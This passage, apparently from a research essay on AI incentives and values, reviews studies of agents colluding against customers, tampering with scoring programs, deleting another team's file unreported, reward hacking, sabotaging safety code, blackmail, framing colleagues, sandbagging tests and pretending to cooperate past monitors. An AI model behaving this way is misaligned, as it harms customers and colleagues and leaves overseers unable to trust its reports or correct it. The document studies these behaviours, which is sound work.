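Pierucci and colleagues conclude that prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise, while enforced consequences can. That fairly describes their experiment, but they did not test trained values. The prohibition was a paragraph in a prompt whose first instruction was to maximise profit. Kutasov and colleagues turned extra instructions into a lasting disposition by training on the answers those instructions produced, and Lu and colleagues found that training changed GPT-4o in ways that a prompt had not. A model trained to dislike cheating customers might have ignored the same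 opportunity to collude, whether or not the prompt prohibited it.

The sanctions also reached the models as text. Each round, the prompt stated whether the firm and its rival were each under review or paying penalties. It also included instructions for recovering, beginning with "Diversify across commodities", which was the behaviour the researchers were measuring. The prohibition also instructed firms not to specialise, but its wording was the same every time, whereas the notices changed with the firm's own conduct.

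So we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from losing money and how much from a regulator repeatedly telling each firm what to do. Sending the same notices without fines would help separate the two. The institution also had an advantage because the researchers tried several versions of it in pilot runs and kept one that reduced severe collusion, but they describe no similar search for a better-worded prohibition. They did collect all the reported results in fresh runs after settling on the design.

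The threat of sanctions also doesn't fully explain the drop in collusion. In 81 of the 90 governed runs, at least one firm received a warning or worse, and the institution imposed 427 fines. If the firms had read the rules, calculated that collusion was no longer profitable and stopped, the institution would have had much less to punish.

The tiers are an imperfect measure of harm to customers. At the equilibrium of the market described above, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other, the price is $63, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. Suppose the firms instead agreed to make 30 units of each product. They would charge $70, the same price as under complete market division, and each would earn $1,500. Yet this run would fall into tier 0, because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The institution might notice the arrangement, since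 it also looks for firms whose quantities stay suspiciously alike, but the tier would not reflect it. If each firm instead made 60 units of a different product and 20 of the other, customers would pay only $60, but the run would fall into tier 3.

Profits fell by 16% under the institution, which suggests that customers may have gained. But some of that money went on fines.

Lu and colleagues provide a rough version of the missing comparison. They put their trained agents into a different market, where two firms repeatedly set prices, and did not change the incentives. When the prompt encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged close to the price a monopolist would choose. The selfish agent charged less, and the moral agent charged the least, though still more than the competitive equilibrium price. When the prompt emphasised competition, the selfish agent charged the equilibrium price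 and the moral agent charged well below it. The moral agent's prices also changed the least between the two prompts.

Trained values can therefore restrain collusion without any fines, but it is strange that these values did. Two firms that ask "What if the other did the same?" and count only their own profits should both want high prices, because they earn most when both charge a lot. The formula, like the table of market profits, leaves out the customers, so a model that had learned only the formula should have colluded more readily than the selfish one. The model seems to have learned something else from its examples, perhaps a general idea of fair dealing that it associates with being moral. The result was good for customers, but nobody could have predicted it from the formula.

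### Different models in the same situation

Models in the same situation behave differently, so incentives don't settle everything. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, which is part of a public tracker of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

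| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The individual figures are imprecise. For example, the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its place among the best models is uncertain. But chance cannot explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Every model had the same shortcuts available in the scenarios, and the models differed in whether they took them.

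This is strong evidence that dispositions matter, but weaker evidence for any particular way of instilling them. A developer may have lowered its model's rate of cheating by teaching it principles or by penalising cheating during training. Ability may also matter, since a model that can't do the task honestly has more reason to look for a shortcut. The results don't sort models into good and bad either. According to Faisal, the models ranked very differently on resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and Google's newest models were among the best. A low rate in one set of scenarios also doesn't mean that cheating has gone away. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

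The opposite test keeps the model the same and changes the incentives. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o six versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The table shows how many points the second player could gain by defecting after the first player cooperated, and how often the second player cooperated instead. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory study.

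| Points gained by defecting | Humans cooperating | GPT-4o cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15% | 90% |
| 35 | 20% | 100% |
| 25 | 31% | 98% |
| 15 (two versions) | 29% and 40% | 100% in both |
| 5 | 50% | 98% |

People gave in more often when the temptation was larger, but GPT-4o hardly reacted. Raising the stated value of each point from 50 cents to $5,000 in the prompt made no difference. None of the models would actually be paid, yet o3-mini and o4-mini, two small models trained to reason at length, almost never cooperated in the same games.

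An agent that cared about the other player's points would have played differently from GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's behaviour looks generous. In the game in the first row of the table, GPT-4o gave up 45 points by cooperating and the other player gained only 35, so concern for the other player would explain this only if GPT-4o valued the other's points more than its own. If the first player *defected* in that game, cooperating would have lost GPT-4o 5 points and given the other player 75. An agent that valued the other's points at a tenth of its own would have cooperated, but GPT-4o did so only 2% of the time. These choices fit better with a dislike of coming out ahead, or with a habit of returning whatever treatment it received. Lu and colleagues suggest that it may have been applying a fixed rule to cooperate when possible.

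A designer who watched GPT-4o in one of these games could easily attribute the wrong values to it. A fine on defection would also have had little effect, since the model rarely defected against cooperators even when it stood to gain 45 points.

### Roles that outweigh payoffs

GPT-4o's habits came from its training. An operator can also give a model a character in the prompt, and sometimes that is enough to make it disregard the payoffs. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four copies of a model play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or to produce cleanly. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, the green choices formed an equilibrium, for example because a carbon tax wiped out the profits from pollution. In the other 12, pollution was the equilibrium. In one of these, a trade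 embargo made clean production impossible, while profits from polluting rose sevenfold.

The researchers varied whether the agents received a description of their character's motives and whether they saw a full table of payoffs. With the descriptions, groups almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see that it was profitable. Removing the descriptions alone did not change this. When the researchers also showed the payoffs, the two Qwen models reached the polluting equilibrium in 65–90% of cases, but the Llama and Mistral models still did not.

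The agents' roles may have given them something like values that outweighed the incentives. Another possibility is that the payoffs in the table did not measure what the agents wanted. An activist who cares about the environment, for example, is not making a mistake by accepting less money to campaign for it.

The models were also poor at following payoffs in general. In the scenarios that favoured green choices, the larger Qwen model reached an equilibrium 96.1% of the time with character descriptions and hidden payoffs, but only 16.6% of the time without the descriptions and with the payoffs visible. It had all the information it needed in the second case, so removing the descriptions did not make it a reliable profit maximiser. The group reaches the green equilibrium only if all four agents choose correctly, so a model that chose correctly about 64% of the time would produce a similar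 rate. All four models are small, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters for those whose names give a size, and a stronger model might handle a table of sixteen outcomes better.

In the Cournot market, the character descriptions had a much larger effect than the written prohibition, although both were only text in a prompt. The descriptions defined the model's identity, whereas the prohibition only ruled out certain actions for a model that was maximising profit. The character in these scenarios usually favoured the outcome that the researchers classed as green, but an operator could just as easily write one that favours pollution.

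### Whether good values survive bad company

Developers mostly test a model's values while it works alone, but agents increasingly work in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents to study what happens when one member of a team cheats to pass an automated check. Models that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the shared record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of teammates cheated too.

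Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, and in a test where an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34% still cheated. An agent that cares only about results has much less reason to copy a method that failed than one that worked. Cheating also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

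These results count against both methods. A disposition that seemed sound when the agent worked alone failed after a single example of cheating, and rejecting the cheat did not undo the effect. But rejection is a mild penalty, and it fell on the teammate rather than on the agent that was about to cheat, so Vaid's results do not rule out that a serious penalty for each offender would work better. They do suggest that an operator should remove examples of cheating from the shared record, because other agents may learn from them even if they carry a warning.

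Training could in principle make values more durable. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on their documents persisted, and grew, through a later round of reinforcement learning. But those tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, and rewards that agree with a model's values are unlikely to erode them. A harder test is whether the values last when cheating is rewarded.

### Whether good values survive competition

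Values that withstand training and interaction with badly behaved agents can still disappear if nobody copies the agents that have them. For example, in the original prisoner's dilemma with random partners, selection eliminates agents that care enough about others to cooperate.

The outcome depends on whom they meet. Suppose each agent has a chance *r* of meeting one of its own type and otherwise meets somebody at random. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, the average scores are:

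cooperators: 2*r* + 2(1 − *r*)*x*

defectors: 1 + 2(1 − *r*)*x*

Cooperators therefore do better when 2*r* is more than 1, that is, when *r* is above one half. They then no longer need protection from a regulator, because cooperators mostly meet each other and get 2 points, while defectors mostly meet each other and get 1.

An agent with a Kantian weight of *k* calculates as if, with probability *k*, its partner will make the same choice it does. This is a mistake when it faces a single stranger, because its choice has no effect on the stranger's. But in a population where agents mostly meet their own type, the agents that reason this way are the ones that spread.

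AI agents could often be in that position, because many of them are copies of a few models. But the copies also have to deal mostly with each other and behave the same way when they do. In the ungoverned Cournot market, pairs of the same model averaged tier 3.0 and mixed pairs averaged 3.2, so copies were no better than different models at cooperating as sellers, which harms customers.

Incentives and selective partnerships can work together to support cooperation. If agents have a chance *r* of meeting their own type and defection carries an expected penalty *f*, cooperators do better when 2*r* + *f* is more than 1. If that chance is 30%, the penalty has to exceed only 0.4 instead of 1. Values can also reduce the penalty needed. An agent that gives the other player's points a weight of 0.3 would defect without a penalty, but an expected penalty above 0.4 is enough to stop it. This lower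 threshold doesn't help if the agent can pretend to cooperate, because it then escapes the penalty.

Good values can also be worth money to whoever uses the agent. In the earlier example of the solver and the auditor, the auditor loses 2 points per check and checks a quarter of the answers, so it loses half a point per answer on average. A solver with no wish to misbehave makes those checks unnecessary and gives no bad answers. A buyer should be willing to pay more for it, and developers would then compete to supply it.

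But the buyer has to know which solver it is getting. Public tests such as Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* can help, and they let developers profit from good behaviour. They also give developers a reason to train for the test, and Anthropic's experience with blackmail shows that a model can pass a test while still misbehaving elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but a developer could still write thousands of similar ones, as Anthropic did.

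## How incentives change values

Incentives can change values. A developer with an incentive to do well on a public test trains its model for that test, and the training may change the model's values. A fine can even weaken the motive it was meant to reinforce.

### Selection among preferences

The replicator equation describes how strategies spread. Economists also study which *preferences* spread, using the indirect evolutionary approach. Each agent does whatever it likes best, but how many copies it leaves depends on its material payoff, such as money or food. So an agent can care about things that don't help it spread, and selection determines whether such preferences persist.

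Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, works through an example in which two people fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort *x* and the other puts in *y*, the first gets

(10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*²

Two people who fish the same lake and care only about their own payoff each put in an effort of 4 and get 16. Now suppose a spiteful newcomer takes the place of one of them, and each person can see what the other wants. When deciding how hard to fish, the newcomer subtracts half of the other person's payoff from their own. The newcomer raises their effort to 4.52, and the other person cuts back to 3.87 because a more crowded lake makes fishing less worthwhile. The newcomer gets 16.02, slightly more than 16, so spite spreads.

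Being this spiteful does not make anyone better off for long, because two such people get only 14.8 each when they meet. By Alger's formula, the only stable weight on the other person's payoff is −0.2, and people in a population with that weight get 15.6 each.

If the minus sign in front of *y*/2 becomes a plus, each person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in a team. The stable weight is then about +0.33. Changing only the payoffs has replaced a mildly spiteful population with an altruistic one.

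Spite and altruism are advantageous in this example because other people can see them and adjust. If preferences are private, the spiteful newcomer fishes too hard and nobody fishes less in response. Alger reports that with private preferences and random partners, selection favours agents that care only about their own payoff.

### When like meets like

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) keep preferences private but drop the assumption that partners are random. They allow almost any preferences, and their analysis singles out the Kantian kind that Lu and colleagues trained into GPT-4o. An agent with Kantian preferences values its own payoff and also the payoff it would get if the other agent acted exactly as it does. The stable Kantian weight *k* equals *r*, the chance that a rare newcomer meets its own type.

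In the fishing game, suppose a rare newcomer has an even chance of meeting its own type, so *r* is one half. The table compares how well each of three populations does with the best any newcomer could do against it.

| Kantian weight *k* in the population | Effort | Payoff | Newcomer's best effort | Newcomer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 3.60 | 16.20 |
| 0.5 | 3.64 | 16.53 | 3.64 | 16.53 |
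| 1 | 3.33 | 16.67 | 3.67 | 16.81 |

A selfish population loses to newcomers that fish a little less, because half the time the newcomers meet each other and share a healthier lake. A fully Kantian population earns the most, but it loses to newcomers that fish a little more. The agents already there do at least as well as any newcomer only when *k* is one half. This is because a newcomer's average payoff gives weight 1 − *r* to the case where the other agent does what everyone here does, and weight *r* to the case where the other agent does what the newcomer does. An agent with *k* equal to *r* already maximises that same formula.

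The rule for who meets whom is part of the incentive structure. If one operator often pairs agents with copies of themselves, another pairs them at random, and both keep the agents that earn the most, the two operators would select for different values, even if neither thinks about values.

It is less clear that these values are Kantian. In the fishing game, an ordinary altruist who gives the other person's payoff a weight of one half also settles on an effort of 3.64, so selection would not favor either type over the other. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, argue that this is typical. They also find a loophole in Alger and Weibull's definition of stability, which requires a type to earn more than rare newcomers in every equilibrium. Some games have no equilibrium of the kind the definition allows, so the Kantian type counts as stable automatically.

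Akdeniz and colleagues try to close the loophole by letting agents choose at random between actions, or letting two partners take different roles. Each repair has two versions. In one, Kantians and altruists can behave differently, but when they do, altruists can invade a Kantian population and Kantians can't invade an altruistic one. In the other, Kantians are safe from invasion, but every equilibrium among them is also an equilibrium among altruists. This criticism undermines the claim that selection favours specifically Kantian concern, but not the broader point that selection can favour some concern beyond one's own payoff when agents tend to meet others like themselves.

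### Recognition and complexity

Visible preferences raise another possibility, which might rescue the fishers from spite. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if agents can see each other's preferences and any preference can arise, a stable population must be *efficient*, meaning that its members do as well against each other as the game allows. Otherwise newcomers could imitate the existing agents when they meet them and choose something better when they meet each other. In the lake, such newcomers would fish as hard as everyone else against the spiteful majority, but at 3.33 among themselves, for 16.67 instead of 15.6. Economists call this trick a *secret handshake*. (The theorem itself covers games with a limited number of actions, whereas effort in the lake can take any value.)

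But *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds a penalty for complicated strategies and finds that it blocks the secret handshake, because an agent that always does the same thing is simpler than one that has to recognise its own kind. In a single game, the penalty also works against preferences in general. An agent that always fishes at 4 needs to know only that number and never has to consider what anyone else wants, so its rule is the only evolutionarily stable one.

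With many different games, the advantage can reverse. An agent with a fixed action for each of a hundred games needs a hundred numbers, while an agent that cares about others to a certain degree can use that one weight to work out what to do in every game. In the paper's simulations, altruism or spite became stable again once the penalty for each game-specific number was large enough. A general-purpose AI model seems closer to the case with many games, though the paper assumes that agents know each other's preferences, which is a strong assumption for two language models.

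### Fines that weaken a motive

Incentives may also change the values of people already in a group. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price*, which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000. They followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks and counted the parents who picked up their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, roughly $3, for being more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

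Late pick-ups at the six centres rose and settled at about twice their earlier level. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but parents kept coming late as often as they had while it was in place.

A fine for defecting should never make an agent with fixed values less likely to cooperate, but it easily can if it also lowers the agent's concern for others. In the original prisoner's dilemma, an agent that gives the other player's points a weight of *w* and expects a fine of *f* for defecting prefers cooperating to defecting by 2*w* − 1 + *f* points.

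| Situation | *w* | *f* | Preference for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 0.6 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Small fine, concern unchanged | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Small fine, concern halved | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Larger fine, concern halved | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Fine removed, concern still halved | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 |

A fine can weaken the concern that already motivated people to behave well, an effect economists call *crowding out*. A small fine can therefore make behavior worse even when a larger one would have improved it. Removing the fine doesn't help unless the original concern returns.

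Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation in which nobody's values change. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late; the teacher might complain, or the centre might ask them to leave. The $3 fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and parents still believed this after the fine was removed. The pattern of late pick-ups fits both this explanation and one in which parents stopped feeling guilty about taking up the teacher's time.

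The economist Samuel Bowles has tried to work out when incentives have this effect. In 2012 he and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives can weaken moral motives or strengthen them, with weakening more common. They describe four ways it can happen:

- The incentive reveals something about the person who set it, such as distrust.
- It suggests what kind of situation this is, for example a market, where it is normal to look after oneself.
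- It makes people feel controlled.
- It affects how people acquire new preferences over time.

Only the last of these is clearly a change in values. The others could disappear when the incentive is removed, because people may have stable values that they apply differently in a shop than in a friend's kitchen.

A 2003 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach fits the idea that people react to what an incentive reveals. One student could invest money with another, say how much they wanted back, and in some versions threaten a fine for returning less. Students returned least when the investor threatened the fine and most when the investor could have threatened it but chose not to. The fine was available in both cases, so the difference came from the investor's choice.

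In contrast, Bowles points to Ireland, which introduced a 15-cent charge for plastic shopping bags in 2002. Bag use fell by more than 90%. The charge was smaller than the fine in Haifa, but it followed a public campaign about litter, and Bowles thinks it reinforced a moral message instead of replacing one. That is plausible, but shoppers pay for each bag at the till and can easily bring one from home, so the price alone may explain much of the drop.

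A fine might change a person's preferences over several months, but a language model that reads about one in its prompt can't acquire new preferences that way unless somebody trains it. The model might still take the fine as a hint about what kind of situation it is in. During training, how the model interprets an incentive may affect which preferences it acquires.

### Rewards that become dispositions

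Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the numbers inside it, so the effect of a reward can last after the reward is gone, and so it matters which behavior earned the reward. Developers often reward coding models for passing automatic tests, but a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem, for instance by making the program exit before the tests run. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

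In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers taught a model about several reward hacks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those hacks worked. At about the point when the model learned to hack, it also started to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded and that had nothing to do with passing coding tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better behaved than it was. When researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

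The researchers then changed one line of the training prompt to tell the model that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model hacked as much as before, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated both results with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and told the model about the available hacks. As a control, they trained the same model on a version with the loopholes closed. They then tested the models in conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and gave them chances to stop a new monitoring system through blackmail and to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

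Models that learned to reward hack became more misaligned, but those that learned under a prompt containing the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. The amount of cheating doesn't explain the difference, because by the end of training the hacking models were cheating almost 100% of the time with or without the prompt.

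The same reward for the same behaviour can therefore produce different values, depending on how the model interprets the behaviour. This is probably because the text a model first learns from links cheating with other bad behaviour. Rewarding a cheat that the model treats as wrong also strengthens the other bad behaviour, while rewarding a cheat that it has permission to use does not. This resembles Bowles's idea that an incentive suggests to people what kind of situation they are in, except that in training the effect can outlast the situation.

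Jose and Stastny also tried to change how the model understood reward hacking before it learned to hack. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws, and the model then spoke well of the practice and defended it in debate. But after learning to hack without a permissive prompt, it was *more* misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37–0.55 against 0.25–0.36. A model's stated view of an incentive is evidently a poor guide to what it will learn from that incentive. The researchers used one model and far less text than a developer would, and they note that larger-scale training might work better.

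### How dependable is the effect?

Other replications gave more mixed results. At Britain's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's study with four open-weight models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of their models learned to hack, but how much they misbehaved in other ways varied widely. After learning about the hacks from documents, one small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials. A second run with a different random seed gave 39%, and two runs of a larger Olmo model gave 25% and 15%. When the researchers instead described the hacks in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to hack but its wider behaviour hardly worsened. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports another case of a model that learned to hack without becoming severely misaligned.

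Permission to hack did not clearly help in the British study either. Across six versions of the training prompt, the models that had it produced the most blackmail and framing, the opposite of what Anthropic found. But the rates were mostly low, and Golechha and colleagues acknowledged that the margins of error make it hard to conclude much.

So rewarding a cheat can damage a model's character, but it doesn't always. Anthropic and the institute used different models, training tasks and training methods, and nobody yet knows which of these differences matters most. Developers therefore can't infer much about the next training run from one that did no wider harm.

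### Training for an audience

Reward hacking exploits a mistake in the tests, but a reward can also teach bad habits when it works as intended. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Each model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. It wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In one variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience would think of both versions.

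The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found a problem in messages about new items, before and after training with the audience's thoughts.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
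| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The researchers had told the models to stick to the facts. But in one sales pitch, a trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, a trained model changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

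The largest change El and Zou report is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts in their table. Most of the other changes are small, and Llama's disinformation on social media fell. It is also unclear how much of the rise comes from competition. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, the largest relative increase in the sales test, yet its pitches beat the untrained model's almost exactly half the time. If customers had rewarded lying, the trained model should have won more often. Training a model on versions picked at random would show how much its honesty declines without an audience.

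The tests also covered only the kinds of writing that the models had practised. They show that a model can pick up a habit of exaggerating from an audience that never asked for it, but not that the model came to value truth less outside those kinds of writing.

### Good behaviour that spreads and lasts

If rewarding one kind of bad behaviour can make a model worse in general, rewarding good behaviour might make it better in general. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wrote conversations in which traits such as honesty, fairness and caution were hard to maintain, and rewarded good responses. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model got the same amount of training without them.

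The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests of good behaviour, and significantly worse on only three. In a stricter version, these conversations were all about health. That model still cheated less on programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly, and its score for avoiding cheats on them rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

The researchers also ran a control in which they kept the same conversations but rewarded the model for being helpful and following instructions. On the ten tests they compared, this produced no significant improvement, whereas rewarding good behaviour improved seven. The gains must therefore have come from the reward rather than the topics of the conversations.

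Some of the specially trained model's gain came from caution. It refused or partly refused 24% of the time on the tests, compared with 13% for the comparison model, and it also refused slightly more often in everyday chats. But when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered, the specially trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

To test whether the behaviour would last, the researchers gave the models a prompt that told them to play a bad doctor. This lowered the comparison model's average score on health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, but the other model's score fell only from 0.46 to 0.34. The other model responded just as well as the comparison model to a prompt that asked for better medical advice, so training had not simply made it ignore its instructions.

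They then trained models to give bad medical advice. The specially trained model again held up better, losing 0.08 points on a general test of misalignment while another model lost 0.36. This result is weaker than it looks because the other model had no reinforcement learning. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, any long course of reinforcement learning might make a model harder to corrupt. If so, it would presumably also make bad habits harder to remove.

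### Where incentives and values come apart

For a model whose weights stay fixed, incentives and values are clearly distinct. The contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment changed how the models played but could not have changed their weights. If such a model keeps a memory or reads shared records, an incentive's effect can still outlast the incentive, though an operator can delete the records. Vaid's agents read shared records in this way when they copied a teammate's cheat on a new problem.

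If agents learn from their rewards, or if operators copy the agents that earn most, changing incentives can also change values, and it becomes harder to say what a good incentive is. When a monitor fails to catch a fixed agent pretending to cooperate, it misses one offence. If the agent is being trained, each miss also makes it more likely to pretend again, and Anthropic's results suggest that the miss may teach the agent something about what sort of agent it is.

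Telling the agent that pretending is allowed might protect the rest of its character, but it would go on pretending. Closing the loopholes seems to be a better remedy where possible. In Jose and Stastny's control, models trained with the loopholes closed had no hack to learn and did not show the rise in misalignment that came with hacking.

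## Setting incentives when the agents' values are unknown

Training can leave a model with values that its developer didn't intend and can't easily see. But to set a fine, a designer has to know roughly what an agent stands to gain by misbehaving. A designer who doesn't know this can use a rule that works tolerably for every agent they might face, or try to get agents to reveal their values. Bergemann and colleagues give the most general account of what both approaches can achieve.

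In their model, an agent's *type* describes its preferences, the actions it is able to take, its beliefs about the world, and how much it will learn before acting. The agent knows its type, while the designer can only assign a probability to each possible type. The designer commits to a rule in advance, and events then run as follows:

1. The agent reports a type. The report can be an answer in an interview, a score on a test or a record of past behaviour.
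2. The rule responds with a recommended plan and a reward for each action. A reward of minus infinity prohibits the action.
3. The agent privately learns something about the situation.
4. The agent acts.

An able agent can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. In experiments that Bergemann and colleagues cite, AI models sandbagged when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A weak agent can't pass a test that demands skills it lacks. The paper's model therefore assumes that able agents can imitate less able ones but not the reverse. This assumption fails if a weak agent can pass the test by cheating.

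### Honesty and obedience

Suppose some rule, however complicated, leads each type of agent to behave in a certain way. The designer can get the same behaviour with a simpler rule, by asking each agent for its type and recommending what that type would have done under the original rule. An agent gains nothing by lying, because it could have acted like another type under the original rule and chose not to. This is the *revelation principle*, and it means the designer only has to consider rules under which agents do best by reporting honestly and following the recommendation. The principle guarantees that honest play is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

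The designer has to secure honesty and obedience together. Suppose an agent that shows its full ability gets important work under close supervision, while one that seems weak gets simple work and little supervision. An able agent's payoffs might be:

| | Obeys | Disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Shows its ability** | 2 | 1 |
| **Pretends to be weak** | 1 | 4 |

An agent lowers its payoff if it only disobeys or only pretends, but doubles its payoff if it does both, so a developer who tested honesty and obedience separately would find nothing wrong.

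### A limit on a biased agent

Most of Bergemann and colleagues' examples use the same simple payoffs. The right action is a number *θ* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the agent takes action *a*, the designer loses (*a* − *θ*)² and the agent loses (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is the agent's bias. For example, *θ* could be the share of a budget that a task needs, which only the agent learns. An agent with a bias of 0.3 always wants to spend 30% of the budget more than the task needs.

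If the agent is free to choose, it spends *θ* + 0.3 and the designer loses 0.09. Without the agent, the designer would do best to spend half the budget every time, for an average loss of about 0.083, so giving this agent free choice is worse than not using it. If the designer caps spending at 0.7, the agent hits the cap whenever *θ* is above 0.4, and in those cases the right amount averages 0.7. The cap reduces the designer's overall average loss to 0.054. In general, the best cap is 1 − *b* for any bias *b* up to one half.

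An agent can therefore be worth using even if its values differ somewhat from its user's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) adds that delegating to an agent can be rational if it does well enough on the problems it is likely to face, even if it would do badly on others.

If the designer knows the bias, a price works better than a cap. Charging the agent 2*b* for each unit of spending, here 0.6, makes *θ* its best choice, and the designer loses nothing. If the charge can't go above 0.4, it cancels only 0.2 of the bias and the agent still overspends by 0.1.

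### When tests sort good agents from bad

Suppose the designer now faces one of two equally likely agents. The less able one can spend at most 0.8, and the more able one can spend up to 1. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other 0.3. A test can show whether an agent is the more able one, but not how biased it is.

If the more capable agent is less biased, the designer can give a cap of 0.9 to an agent that passes the test and 0.7 to one that fails. The more capable agent has no reason to fail on purpose, because it would get a lower cap, and the less capable agent can't pass. The designer does as well as if they had known both biases.

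If the abler agent is more biased, the designer would want to give it the tighter cap, but the agent would then deliberately fail the test to get the looser one. The best remaining option is a single cap of about 0.776 for everyone, which makes the test useless. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities, though only for rules that set an upper limit. If moderately able agents are the most biased, the best rule gives them a common cap and gives a looser cap to agents that prove they are exceptionally able.

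The designer has to know which case applies. The table shows the average loss from each policy.

| Policy | Abler agent is less biased | Abler agent is more biased |
|---|---|---|
| One cap of 0.776 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Cap of 0.9 after a pass, 0.7 after a fail | 0.031 | 0.039 |

Using the test gains 0.002 if the designer is right about the agents and loses 0.006 if the designer is wrong. These two caps do better than the single cap only if the designer is more than about 77% sure that the more capable agent is less biased.

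The test also happens only once in this model, and the designer's beliefs never change. Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows* contrasts this with local electricity markets, where devices bid for power every few minutes and a rising price corrects excess demand. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the model over time. The designer can then reward good behaviour with future access, even where no immediate payment would be large enough.

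### Why a bonus for honesty may not work

A price of 2*b* per unit would make any cap unnecessary if agents reported their biases truthfully. Suppose both agents are equally able, so each can pass for the other, and the designer allows any spending between 0 and 1. An agent that reports a bias of 0.1 pays 0.2 per unit, and one that reports 0.3 pays 0.6. An agent whose true bias is 0.3 would rather report 0.1, because it would pay less per unit and could overspend by 0.2.

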